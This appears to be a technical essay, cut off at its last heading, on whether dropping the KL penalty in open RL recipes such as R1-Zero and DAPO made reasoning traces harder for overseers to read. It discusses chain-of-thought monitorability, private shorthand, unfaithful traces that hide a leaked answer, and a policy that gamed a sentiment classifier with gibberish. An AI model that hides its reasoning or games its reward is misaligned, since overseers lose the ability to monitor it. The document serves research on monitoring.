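# Removing the KL penalty in open reinforcement learning recipes: what happened to the readability of reasoning traces

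## The KL penalty and what counts as a readable reasoning trace

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it gives a final answer. This written work is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind many openly published training recipes, adds a KL penalty, which lowers the training score as the probabilities the model gives to texts move away from those of a frozen earlier copy. Since 2025 many open recipes have weakened or dropped the penalty.

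The change matters because people read traces for more than the answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a model that reasons in natural language gives overseers a chance to spot an intention to misbehave, and that changes in training practice could take that chance away. The KL penalty keeps a model close to a copy that learned to write from human text, so traces may have become harder to read without it. There is little published evidence on this. Most recipes report accuracy, trace length, and entropy (how spread out the model's next-word probabilities are). A few measure readability, some mention it in passing, and others do not mention it at all. The lack of any mention is not evidence that the traces stayed readable, since it may only mean that nobody checked.

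### A reward that checks only the answer

In this setting the model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over texts. Given a problem $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible text $y$, where $y$ contains both the trace and the answer. Training needs a number that scores each text. A verifiable reward takes that number from what *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes as an objective verifier: an answer checker, a rule, or a set of tests that run the model's code. For mathematics the usual choice is binary correctness, which *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes as

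$$R(y, y^*) = \mathbf{1}[y \equiv y^*],$$

that is, 1 if the answer in $y$ matches the known answer $y^*$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two traces both reach the correct answer to a problem, 42. One is written in plain English sentences. The other switches between English and Chinese, omits verbs, and uses "lantern" to mean "remainder". Both earn a reward of 1, because the checker extracts the answer and discards everything before it. Wording can affect the reward only through accuracy, so training will reinforce whichever style best helps the model avoid mistakes, whether that is clear sentences or a terse private notation.

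### The GRPO objective

GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question the algorithm samples a group of outputs, scores them, and compares each score with the rest of the group. It then adjusts the policy to maximize

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{avg}_{i}\,\operatorname{avg}_{t}\,\big(S_{i,t}-\beta K_{i,t}\big)\Big],\qquad S_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big).$$

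Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they define. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over questions $q$ from the training set and over groups of $G$ outputs $o_1,\dots,o_G$, which come from $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$, the policy as it stood just before the update. Each output $o_i$ consists of $|o_i|$ tokens (words or fragments of words), and $o_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$. The formula averages over the tokens of each output ($\operatorname{avg}_t$) and then over the outputs in the group ($\operatorname{avg}_i$). At each token, $S_{i,t}$ is the part that depends on the reward and $K_{i,t}$ is the KL term. The ratio

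$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}$$

compares the new and old probabilities of that token, given the question and the tokens before it.

The advantage $\hat A_i$ of output $i$ is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight outputs of which two are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an output receives the same advantage. If one correct output is in English and the other switches to Chinese partway through, the Chinese tokens also receive about 1.73.

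Two parts of the formula limit how far the policy moves, and they work over different distances. Clipping, with its width $\varepsilon$, removes any further gain once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion relative to the old policy. That policy is only one step old, so many small steps can still carry the model a long way. The KL term measures distance from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the checkpoint at which training began (though some recipes replace it with a fresh copy from time to time), and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. The letters stand for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over texts drawn from the policy. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it at each token as

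$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1,$$

which is zero where the two models agree and positive elsewhere. If the policy makes a token ten times as probable as the reference does, the estimate is about 1.4. With the paper's setting of $\beta=0.04$, the cost is about 0.06, which is small next to an advantage of 1.73.

*DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model rather than a rule to compute the reward. The KL penalty in GRPO therefore came from an older practice, and the reasons for that practice bear on whether the penalty was safe to drop.

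### Why training on human preferences used the penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare model outputs, developers fit a reward model that predicts those judgments, and the policy then learns to score well on the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the reward as at best a proxy, and a policy optimized too hard against a proxy will exploit its errors. The reward model is trained only on the kinds of text people compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore justifies the KL constraint as a way to keep the policy within the range of texts where the reward model is accurate, and also to preserve variety in the outputs.

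An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), gives a reason closer to readability. The researchers trained a model to continue book passages in a positive tone. They asked people to judge only the style, and relied on the KL term to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. In a controlled version of the task, they replaced the human judges with a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews and removed the penalty. The model then produced the same string for three quite different passages, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily". The classifier rated these outputs 99.97% positive on average. Adding an entropy bonus only changed which gibberish the model produced.

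This result suggests that something similar could happen in reasoning models, because their reward also covers one property of the text and does not directly cover coherence. The analogy is limited because a model that needs its trace to solve a hard problem cannot fill it with noise and still get the answer right, whereas gibberish can satisfy a sentiment classifier. Rewarding accuracy may therefore keep the trace coherent, at least in whatever form is useful to the model.

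Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that even a perfect reward leads to collapse if it is the only term in the objective, because the best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text or texts. They note that in practice this collapse makes the text less fluent and less diverse.

Replacing the reward model with an answer checker thus addresses only part of the case for the penalty. A checker does not lose accuracy on unfamiliar prose the way a learned model does. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert notes that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization and that recipes for reasoning models often dropped the penalty. The practice has since spread to models that act through tools. The lecture lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models as training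 without the penalty. It also reports that in TMax, a recipe for agents that use a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapse less severe but lowered reward, so the final version set $\beta$ to zero. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) presents the objective without a reference penalty as its main setting, in line with recent work. But Ziegler and colleagues also intended the penalty to keep the text in ordinary language, which a checker does not do.

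### What the penalty does to equally rewarded traces

A short calculation makes that function precise. Set aside clipping and the normalization of rewards, fix one problem $x$, and write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of text $y$. The penalized objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

and the probabilities must sum to one. A standard method for such constrained problems, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) follows in its proof, is to add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

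$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference model with each text reweighted according to its reward. Dividing this expression for a text $a$ by the same expression for a text $b$ removes $Z$ and leaves the odds between them:

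$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the two texts earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the odds are exactly those of the reference model for any positive $\beta$, however small. With $\beta=0$, the objective is just the average reward, so it has the same value whether the policy always writes the clear version, always writes the cryptic one, or mixes the two in any proportion.

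If a clear wording is 99 times as likely as a cryptic one under the reference model, but the cryptic wording earns 0.01 more reward, the odds of the clear wording over the cryptic one at the optimum are $99\times\exp(-0.01/\beta)$ to 1.

| β | Factor applied to the odds | Odds at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.78 | about 77 to 1 for clear |
| 0.02 | 0.61 | about 60 to 1 for clear |
| 0.005 | 0.14 | about 13 to 1 for clear |
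| 0.001 | 0.000045 | about 220 to 1 for cryptic |
| 0 | 0 | all cryptic |

The penalty and the reward are equal at a $\beta$ of roughly 0.0022. A "small" penalty may therefore protect the original wording or do almost nothing, depending on how it compares with the reward at stake.

Two correct answers score the same under a 0-or-1 reward, but a gap of 0.01 could come from an extra component in the reward, such as a bonus for brevity, or from cryptic traces succeeding slightly more often, say 51 times in 100 against 50. In the second case, if training can change only how often the model uses each style, and not which attempts succeed, the average rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 enter the formula and the table applies. If training can also suppress the individual attempts that fail, the optimum at small $\beta$ is close to the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out, and the odds barely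 change, from 99 to 1 to about 97 to 1 ($99\times 50/51$). Real training presumably falls somewhere between these cases.

The derivation also assumes that training reaches the optimum, without clipping or rescaled rewards. GRPO does rescale them. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) derive the policy that GRPO converges to when clipping is ignored. Their formula differs from the exponential one, partly because GRPO's estimate of the KL term has a slightly different gradient from the true divergence. Wordings with equal rewards still keep their reference odds. But dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards effectively replaces $\beta$ with $\beta\sigma$, so the penalty weakens as the rewards in a group become more alike. In the extreme case where the clear and cryptic wordings are the only two outcomes, the size of the reward gap has no effect.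 For large groups and $\beta=0.02$, their formula then gives odds of roughly 2,500 to 1 for the cryptic wording, whereas the table gives 60 to 1 for the clear one. Vojnovic and Yun remark that even at $\beta=0.04$ the outcome may mostly reflect the reward.

Another assumption is that the network can represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when it cannot, a very small $\beta$ may itself drive the policy toward a few outputs, which would defeat the purpose of the penalty. This prediction is qualitative and gives no threshold for $\beta$.

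Traces may stay readable even when $\beta$ is zero. Training starts from the reference model, so clear wording begins with its lead of 99 to 1, and the algorithm can reinforce only what the model writes. Lambert's lecture cites a finding that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to reach solutions close to the starting model even with no penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximizing average reward itself, with the KL term only opposing it. Where rewards tie, that collapse might well favor the wording that was already common. Without the penalty, though, no force would bring the wording back after it has drifted.

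The KL penalty preserves the reference model's habits, whether or not they make traces readable. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same multiplicative form as a drawback, because lines of reasoning that are rare under the reference remain rare even when they earn reward. This helps the reader when it keeps cryptic notation rare, but the penalty also helps preserve language mixing if the reference already mixes languages.

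### How a trace can fail, and how to measure it

Readability, or naturalness, is the extent to which a person can follow a trace as ordinary language. A trace can be hard to read because it mixes languages, turns into gibberish, repeats itself, or drifts into private shorthand that gives familiar words new meanings. These failures need different measurements, so a check for one may miss the others.

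Language mixing is the easiest to count. A language classifier, a small program that labels the language of a passage, can be used to measure the share of traces that contain more than one language. It works less well on equations and very short fragments, which give it little to classify. Researchers must also decide how to treat a trace written entirely in a language other than the user's. Emmons and colleagues give such a trace their lowest score, on the grounds that the person who asked the question should be able to read the reasoning.

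A common measure of gibberish is the text's probability under the reference model, often expressed as perplexity, which is high when the average token is improbable. Strings of random words score badly, but so do unusual, sensible arguments, and a loop of the same sentence may score well because each repetition is easy to predict. The measure also favors runs with the KL penalty. Because the penalty directly limits departures from the reference model's probabilities, these runs will tend to score better whether or not a person would find their traces easier to read. Similarly, a plot of KL divergence during training shows distance from the reference model, not readability. Lambert's lecture shows a run with $\beta=0$ on a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model in which the divergence rises and then wanders, and describes the shape as healthy, but we can't tell from the curve what the traces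 looked like.

Repetition can be measured by counting word sequences that occur more than once, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their summaries. This count misses repetition when a trace makes the same point in different words, so *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures redundancy of meaning, along with length, backtracking, and whether a weaker model can continue a partial trace. Length alone is a poor substitute for the other measures, since a long trace may be clear. Entropy is no better, because a model can be nearly certain of its next word in both good prose and nonsense.

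Private shorthand is the hardest case to detect because its words may all be English, each may be fairly probable, and none need repeat. Detecting it takes a person or model that tries to follow the argument. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote a legibility scale from 0 (gibberish, or a different language from the prompt) to 4 (fully understandable) and had Gemini 2.5 Pro apply it. To test the grader, they damaged good traces, for instance by encoding them, swapping in nonsense words, switching language every few words, or imitating the odd style that earlier work had found in some models' traces. Legibility scores fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum.

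They then graded five reasoning models on difficult benchmarks, counting only correct answers. Scores ran from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% despite occasionally switching to Chinese. These averages can hide bad traces, since a model would score about 99.2% if one trace in sixty were a half-readable mixture and the rest were perfect. It is also unclear whether the passages a model grader marks as hard to read are the ones a person would find difficult. A capable grader might decode shorthand that a person couldn't follow, or might take a word in its usual sense and miss that its meaning has shifted. The researchers say that their metrics could overestimate how easy models are to monitor.

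### Readability is not faithfulness

A trace is faithful if it includes the considerations that actually led to the model's answer. A readable trace may still be unfaithful. For example, if a prompt accidentally contains the answer, the model might copy it and write a tidy derivation that never mentions the leak. A trace that switches between two languages is harder to read, but it could still include every step the model relied on.

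Emmons and colleagues treat legibility and faithfulness separately, partly because faithfulness is so difficult to measure. Nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the trace. They instead score coverage alongside legibility, because it is more practical to measure. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to arrive at the output. An illegible trace can receive a full coverage score if a translator would find every step in it.

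The calculation with $\beta$ concerns only the probabilities of texts. It shows how a penalty can preserve the reference model's way of writing, but if that model writes fluent but incomplete accounts of its reasoning, the penalty would preserve that habit just as well.

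## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: readability problems reported with the penalty in place

Many of the open recipes set out to reproduce R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 after training it to reason by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek reported that the model's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. R1-Zero was trained with a KL penalty, so it is a useful comparison for the later recipes that dropped the penalty.

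### A weak penalty and a moving reference

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text. They skipped the usual step of fine-tuning on worked examples because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Neither part depended on how the model worded its reasoning. During training, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

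According to the revised version of the paper, the KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so the reference changed 25 times before the end. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the policy can move far from the initial reference over thousands of steps, and the researchers reset the reference to balance exploration against stability.

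The penalty was weak. Its coefficient was one-fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*, so making a token ten times as probable as under the reference model adds a penalty of only about 0.0014. With a coefficient this small, the cryptic wording in the earlier example was still strongly favored over the clear one.

The resets weaken the penalty further. Suppose the clear wording again starts 99 to 1 ahead, but the cryptic one earns only 0.001 more reward. With a fixed reference, the optimum is $99\times e^{-1}$, or about 36 to 1 in favor of the clear wording, and it stays there however long training lasts. With resets, those odds become the starting point for the next 400 steps, and the same factor applies again. If each stretch between resets reaches its optimum, the odds of text $a$ over text $b$ after $k$ stretches are

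$$\frac{\pi_k(a)}{\pi_k(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original base model. This is the result of a single run with a coefficient of $\beta/k$. In the example, the cryptic wording takes the lead in the fifth stretch, by step 2,000. Over all 26 stretches, the effective coefficient falls to about 0.00004.

Real training would probably drift more slowly, since 400 steps may not be enough to reach each optimum, and GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the numbers. But after step 400 the penalty no longer compared the traces with the base model's writing, so it could slow a change in style but not reverse one that was already part of the reference.

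Clipping may not have added much restraint. The paper's list of settings for R1-Zero omits the clipping width $\varepsilon$, but the width was 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, the successor model. At that width, clipping does not cap a token's gain until the token is eleven times as probable as it was under the old policy.

### DeepSeek's account of the traces

Guo and colleagues describe R1-Zero's problems as poor readability and language mixing, with English and Chinese occasionally appearing in the same trace. They give no rate for either in this description. "Poor readability" could cover several of the failures described earlier, such as repetition and private shorthand, and each would need a different explanation.

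The researchers suggest in an appendix that the language mixing may have come from the base model, whose training data were mostly Chinese and English. If so, a stronger penalty might have preserved the mixing. Separating the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the base model would require knowing how often DeepSeek-V3-Base switched languages on the same problems before reinforcement learning.

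DeepSeek then built R1 to address these problems. The first reinforcement learning stage of R1 kept the same penalty coefficient and the same 400-step resets. Before that stage, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. It also added a reward for the share of words in the target language, and this reward slightly lowered performance. A stronger penalty therefore does not explain any improvement in readability from R1-Zero to R1.

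The researchers still observed language mixing during R1's training, particularly when prompts involved several languages. In the second reinforcement learning stage, they also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, from 1 to 0.7 because higher temperatures produced incoherent text. A trace's readability therefore depends partly on how the model is run, which became important when outside researchers tried to measure it.

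### The 14-model legibility study

DeepSeek described R1-Zero's readability problems only qualitatively. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), by a researcher who posts as Jozdien, measured the problem by grading traces from 14 models. It reported that R1-Zero, R1 and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their traces, then returned to perfectly coherent prose in their final responses. Claude models' traces were more legible. Traces became less legible as questions became harder, and larger models tended to produce less legible traces than smaller ones trained the same way.

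For R1, the study used the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. The model produced three traces per question, and GPT-4o scored each one for illegibility, with higher scores meaning worse readability. In a later run, the same grader described traces that scored 5 with comments such as "moderately legible with some syntactical errors", while the garbled traces in the original data scored higher.

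As quoted in online discussion of the study, the average scores were 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for the distilled models, which are smaller models trained on R1's outputs. The R1 average matches the study's raw data (4.305). However, the study reported that 29.4% of R1's traces scored 7 or above, while a recalculation from the shared data gives 20.3%.

### Faulty hosting

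The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had used R1 extensively and found its traces long but fluent, even on hard questions. To nostalgebraist, the study's examples looked like the output of a badly configured server, which can make R1 produce strings of unrelated words in both its traces and its final answers. Jozdien had used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting the model. He first replied that the hosts returning readable traces seemed to be those labeled as running a quantized R1, a copy whose weights are stored at lower precision.

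To test this, nostalgebraist reran the experiment with the study's code but sent the requests to Novita instead of the original host, Targon. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports the results. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts served R1 at 8-bit precision, so quantization could not explain the difference in results.

| R1 on the same 100 questions | Targon (original data) | Novita (rerun) |
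|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Novita answered the questions more accurately than Targon, which suggests that Targon was the host at fault, since a damaged copy of the model should do worse. The difference was largest where Targon's traces were garbled. On questions where those traces averaged 7 or more, Targon's answers were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%.

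A separate post, *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026), also failed to reproduce the R1 result. It too used Novita, so it does not add a third host. When GPT-4o regraded the original traces, the scores barely changed, so the traces themselves differed and the grader had not become more lenient.

The same post did reproduce the high scores for QwQ, but found that they reflected more than gibberish. Traces with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to receive a high illegibility score, although almost all of the non-English passages in a random sample made sense in context. Traces full of second thoughts, marked by words such as "wait" and "hmm", also tended to score worse. Other grader models, given the same instructions, produced scores that differed significantly from GPT-4o's. A single score cannot distinguish random words from language switching or from backtracking,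 which a reader can still follow step by step.

Jozdien found the rerun convincing. He accepted that bad hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He also mentioned feedback that the grader had inflated the scores of some traces that were legible but hard to follow, which he considered a smaller problem. He thought the QwQ results were probably less sensitive to the choice of host, but he was not confident.

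He argued that the garbled text might still be useful to the model. The study had found that cutting traces off at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggests that the later, less legible part was still helping. In another test, with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, legibility and correctness were barely correlated overall. nostalgebraist replied that the rerun was meant to show only that readable reasoning would have worked better. Both claims can be true, since a garbled passage may be better than no further reasoning and still worse than a clear one.

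### The score for R1-Zero

Neither rerun included R1-Zero, so its score of 4.59 remains unchecked. The study scored R1-Zero only 0.29 points less legible than R1, a small gap next to the standard deviation of 2.13 in R1's scores. But that R1 score came from a faulty host, so the gap is poor evidence that the two models were similarly legible. If the gap were accurate, it would suggest that the fine-tuning and language reward in R1's training did little for readability, even though DeepSeek gave readability as their purpose.

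Comparing R1-Zero's 4.59 with the 2.28 from the rerun of R1 would be just as misleading. The improvement would look large, but some or all of it could come from the change of host. A fair comparison would run both models with the same temperature and grader, on hosts whose accuracy had first been checked against DeepSeek's published results. The rerun of R1 agrees better with the high legibility score that Emmons and colleagues reported for that model, though they used a different scale and graded only traces that led to correct answers.

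### The missing run without a penalty

The best evidence about R1-Zero is still DeepSeek's own description of a model it trained and ran itself. That description supports only the conclusion that a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, measured against a reference model updated every 400 steps, did not prevent poor readability or language mixing. A stronger penalty or a fixed reference might have worked better, particularly against habits the base model did not already have.

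The case also cannot show whether the weak penalty reduced the problem. Testing that would require a second run with $\beta=0$ but the same base model, data and rewards, and a count of readability failures in both runs. Without the penalty, R1-Zero's traces might have been much worse or about the same, or might even have mixed languages less if the mixing came from the base model. When a recipe without a penalty produces mixed-language traces, the missing penalty is not necessarily the cause, since R1-Zero mixed languages with the penalty in place.

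Traces from a later model were relatively readable even though the penalty was weak. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model with a coefficient of 0.0001 and the same 400-step resets, then removed the penalty in later stages. An AI judge found the model's traces more comprehensible than those of four other models. Between stages, however, the researchers had retrained the base model on shortened versions of its best traces, which could account for much of the clarity. They also trained a smaller model with and without the penalty, but compared training stability, not readability.

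## DAPO and Dr. GRPO: the penalty removed by argument rather than by test

In March 2025, two months after R1-Zero appeared, two research groups published revised versions of GRPO without the KL penalty. Each group briefly argued for removing it, but neither reported training the same model with and without it.

### DAPO's reason for dropping the penalty

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) comes mainly from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, on 17,000 mathematics problems, which they rewrote so that every answer is an integer. For instance, where the original answer was $11-2\sqrt{6}$, the new version gives the form of the answer as $k-m\sqrt{n}$ and asks for $k+m+n$, which is 19. The reward is 1 if the model's integer matches and −1 if it does not.

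DAPO gives its reason for removing the KL penalty in a few sentences. It says that reinforcement learning from human feedback aims to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from its starting point. A model that learns to reason at length can end up far from that point, so the paper calls the restriction unnecessary.

Taken literally, this does not follow. If the model would otherwise cross a limit, the limit has an effect, and someone has to decide whether that effect is good or bad before calling the limit unnecessary. Yu and colleagues probably meant that long reasoning requires a large change in the model and that the penalty would hinder that change. Lambert accepts this version of the argument in *Recent reasoning research*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, but only for base models, which have to change a great deal to become reasoning models. He thinks the penalty could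 still help when training starts from a model already tuned to follow instructions.

DAPO may not move the model very far. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares the next-token probabilities of the DAPO-trained model with those of its base model, along traces written for AIME 2024. The two were nearly identical at more than 83% of token positions, compared with more than 98% for SimpleRL, another recipe. The researchers consider DAPO's more widespread changes consistent with its looser clipping and lack of a KL penalty.

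A small share of changed tokens can add up to a large distance, because the KL divergence between two models over a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token. Suppose a trace has 5,000 tokens, the models differ at 17% of them (850 tokens), and each of those contributes 0.1 on average, for a total of 85. If we ignore GRPO's rescaling of rewards, a $\beta$ of 0.04 gives a penalty of 3.4, which is more than the reward gap of 2 between a right and a wrong answer in DAPO. R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001 gives a penalty of 0.085. The larger penalty would probably have prevented the change, while the smaller one would barely have slowed it. The need for a large change is therefore a good reason to avoid a strong penalty, but it does not show that the best $\beta$ is zero.

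A later experiment does support the worry about performance. *ARMOR* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until just before its validation accuracy began to fall, then continued with a KL penalty measured from that best checkpoint. Even with $\beta$ at 0.1, training became unstable after a brief improvement. With the original base model as the reference, performance deteriorated rapidly. The paper suggests that the model can collapse onto a few "shortcut" behaviors with little penalty if the reference model already produces them. These results concern accuracy and stability, and the penalty was added late in training rather than at the start.

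### The climb from 30 to 50 points

Yu and colleagues' main table starts with a run they call "naive GRPO", which scored 30 on AIME 2024, and adds one technique at a time until the score reaches 50. DeepSeek had reported 47 for the same base model. The last column of the table below gives the closest matching runs from *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for verl, the open-source training framework on which DAPO was built.

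| Setup | AIME 2024, original table | AIME 2024, verl's reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Naive GRPO | 30 | no run listed |
| + Overlong Filtering | 36 | no run listed |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 | no run listed |
| + Soft Overlong Punishment | 41 | 44 |
| + Token-level loss | 42 | 50 |
| + Dynamic Sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | 52 |

Overlong Filtering leaves outputs that hit the length limit out of the update. Clip-Higher raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets rare tokens gain probability faster. Soft Overlong Punishment lowers the reward of very long outputs. Dynamic Sampling discards questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, because they give no learning signal under GRPO. The remaining technique, the token-level loss, changes how much each token counts.

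The table has no separate row for removing the KL term. If the baseline had a KL penalty, the researchers must have removed it in a later run, and the effect of removing it is mixed into one of the listed gains. Otherwise, none of their runs in the table had a penalty, and the table has no information about the effect of removing it.

The published material does not settle whether the naive GRPO baseline used a KL penalty. Yu and colleagues cite *DeepSeekMath* for their baseline and print the GRPO objective with its KL term, which suggests that it did. But they list the learning rate, batch size, clipping limits and length limits without giving a value for $\beta$. A later guide from verl (2025) turns the KL loss on for GRPO and off for DAPO, and recommends starting with a coefficient of about 0.001. The guide reflects the framework's convention as of November 2025 and was written around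 a different model, so it is only indirect evidence about the baseline run. The code repository, ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua AIR's *DAPO* (2025), lists training scripts for full DAPO and for an early version that scored 44, but none for naive GRPO. The 50-point result came from an internal version of the code.

The table adds Overlong Filtering first and never removes it, but according to verl, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without it. In the original table, Dynamic Sampling adds 8 points and the token-level loss adds 1. In the reproduction, they add 2 and 6, although the run that scored 44 used different hardware and software versions from the other two. If a technique's apparent gain can shift by five or six points between sets of runs, a modest effect of the KL term would be hard to detect without a dedicated comparison, preferably repeated several times.

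### Gibberish in overlong samples

Yu and colleagues mention text quality twice. When explaining the token-level loss, they note that excessively long samples often contain gibberish and repeated words. Later, when discussing what to monitor during training, they write that very high entropy often goes together with gibberish and repetition. They give no counts or examples. Both remarks are made in passing, but the team had evidently looked at the samples.

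They blame the first problem on the way GRPO averages. Because it takes an average within each output first, every output has the same total weight however long it is. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group at once. With the reward-dependent part of the objective written as $S_{i,t}$, as before, the two versions are

$$\operatorname{avg}_{i}\left(\frac{\sum_{t}S_{i,t}}{|o_i|}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sum_{i,t}S_{i,t}}{|o_1|+\dots+|o_G|}.$$

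Suppose a group has two outputs, a correct one of 1,000 tokens and a rambling, wrong one of 10,000. Under the first rule, each output has half the weight, so a token in the long output counts one-tenth as much as a token in the short one. Training therefore discourages each of the long output's tokens only weakly. Under the second rule, all 11,000 tokens count equally, so the long output has 91% of the total weight.

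The token-level loss discourages gibberish only when the answer is wrong. If a garbled trace of 10,000 tokens ends in the right integer, its advantage is positive, and the loss reinforces the garbled passages with more total weight than the old rule did. The method relies on long, low-quality text usually leading to wrong answers. That seems plausible for random words and endless loops, but less so for language mixing or private shorthand, which may not make the answer any less likely to be right.

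Yu and colleagues judged the change by its effect on entropy and response length, which had both risen under the old rule in a way they considered unhealthy. They also credit the change with more stable training, but they don't report whether gibberish became less common. Because the baseline's $\beta$ is unknown, we can't tell whether the gibberish they saw appeared with or without a KL penalty.

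Another difficulty is that DAPO increases entropy on purpose. In early runs, entropy collapsed and some groups of samples were nearly identical, so the researchers introduced Clip-Higher, which raises the upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.28. An update then has an incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to as much as 0.0128, rather than 0.012. If ten successive updates each reached the limit, the probability would end at about 0.12, rather than 0.06. This helps the model find unusual steps that turn out to be useful, but it would equally help unusual wording that appeared in successful samples. The researchers found that a slow rise in entropy went with better performance, but they do not say at what level of entropy gibberish begins.

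The DAPO paper also prints excerpts from two traces, chosen to show the model reconsidering its work. In one, on the volume of a tetrahedron, the model stops to reconsider the angle between two planes. In the other, it calculates that 54.75 people own all four of a set of items, rejects this because the number must be whole, and tries a different approach. Both excerpts are in ordinary English with standard notation, and a reader can follow them, though the writing is not always elegant. They show that a model trained this way can write readable reasoning, but not how often it does, since the researchers selected them for another purpose and replaced long stretches with ellipses. During training, the team tracked response length, reward, entropy and the average probability of generated tokens, none of which would reveal a gradual loss of readability.

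### Dr. GRPO's reason for setting β to zero

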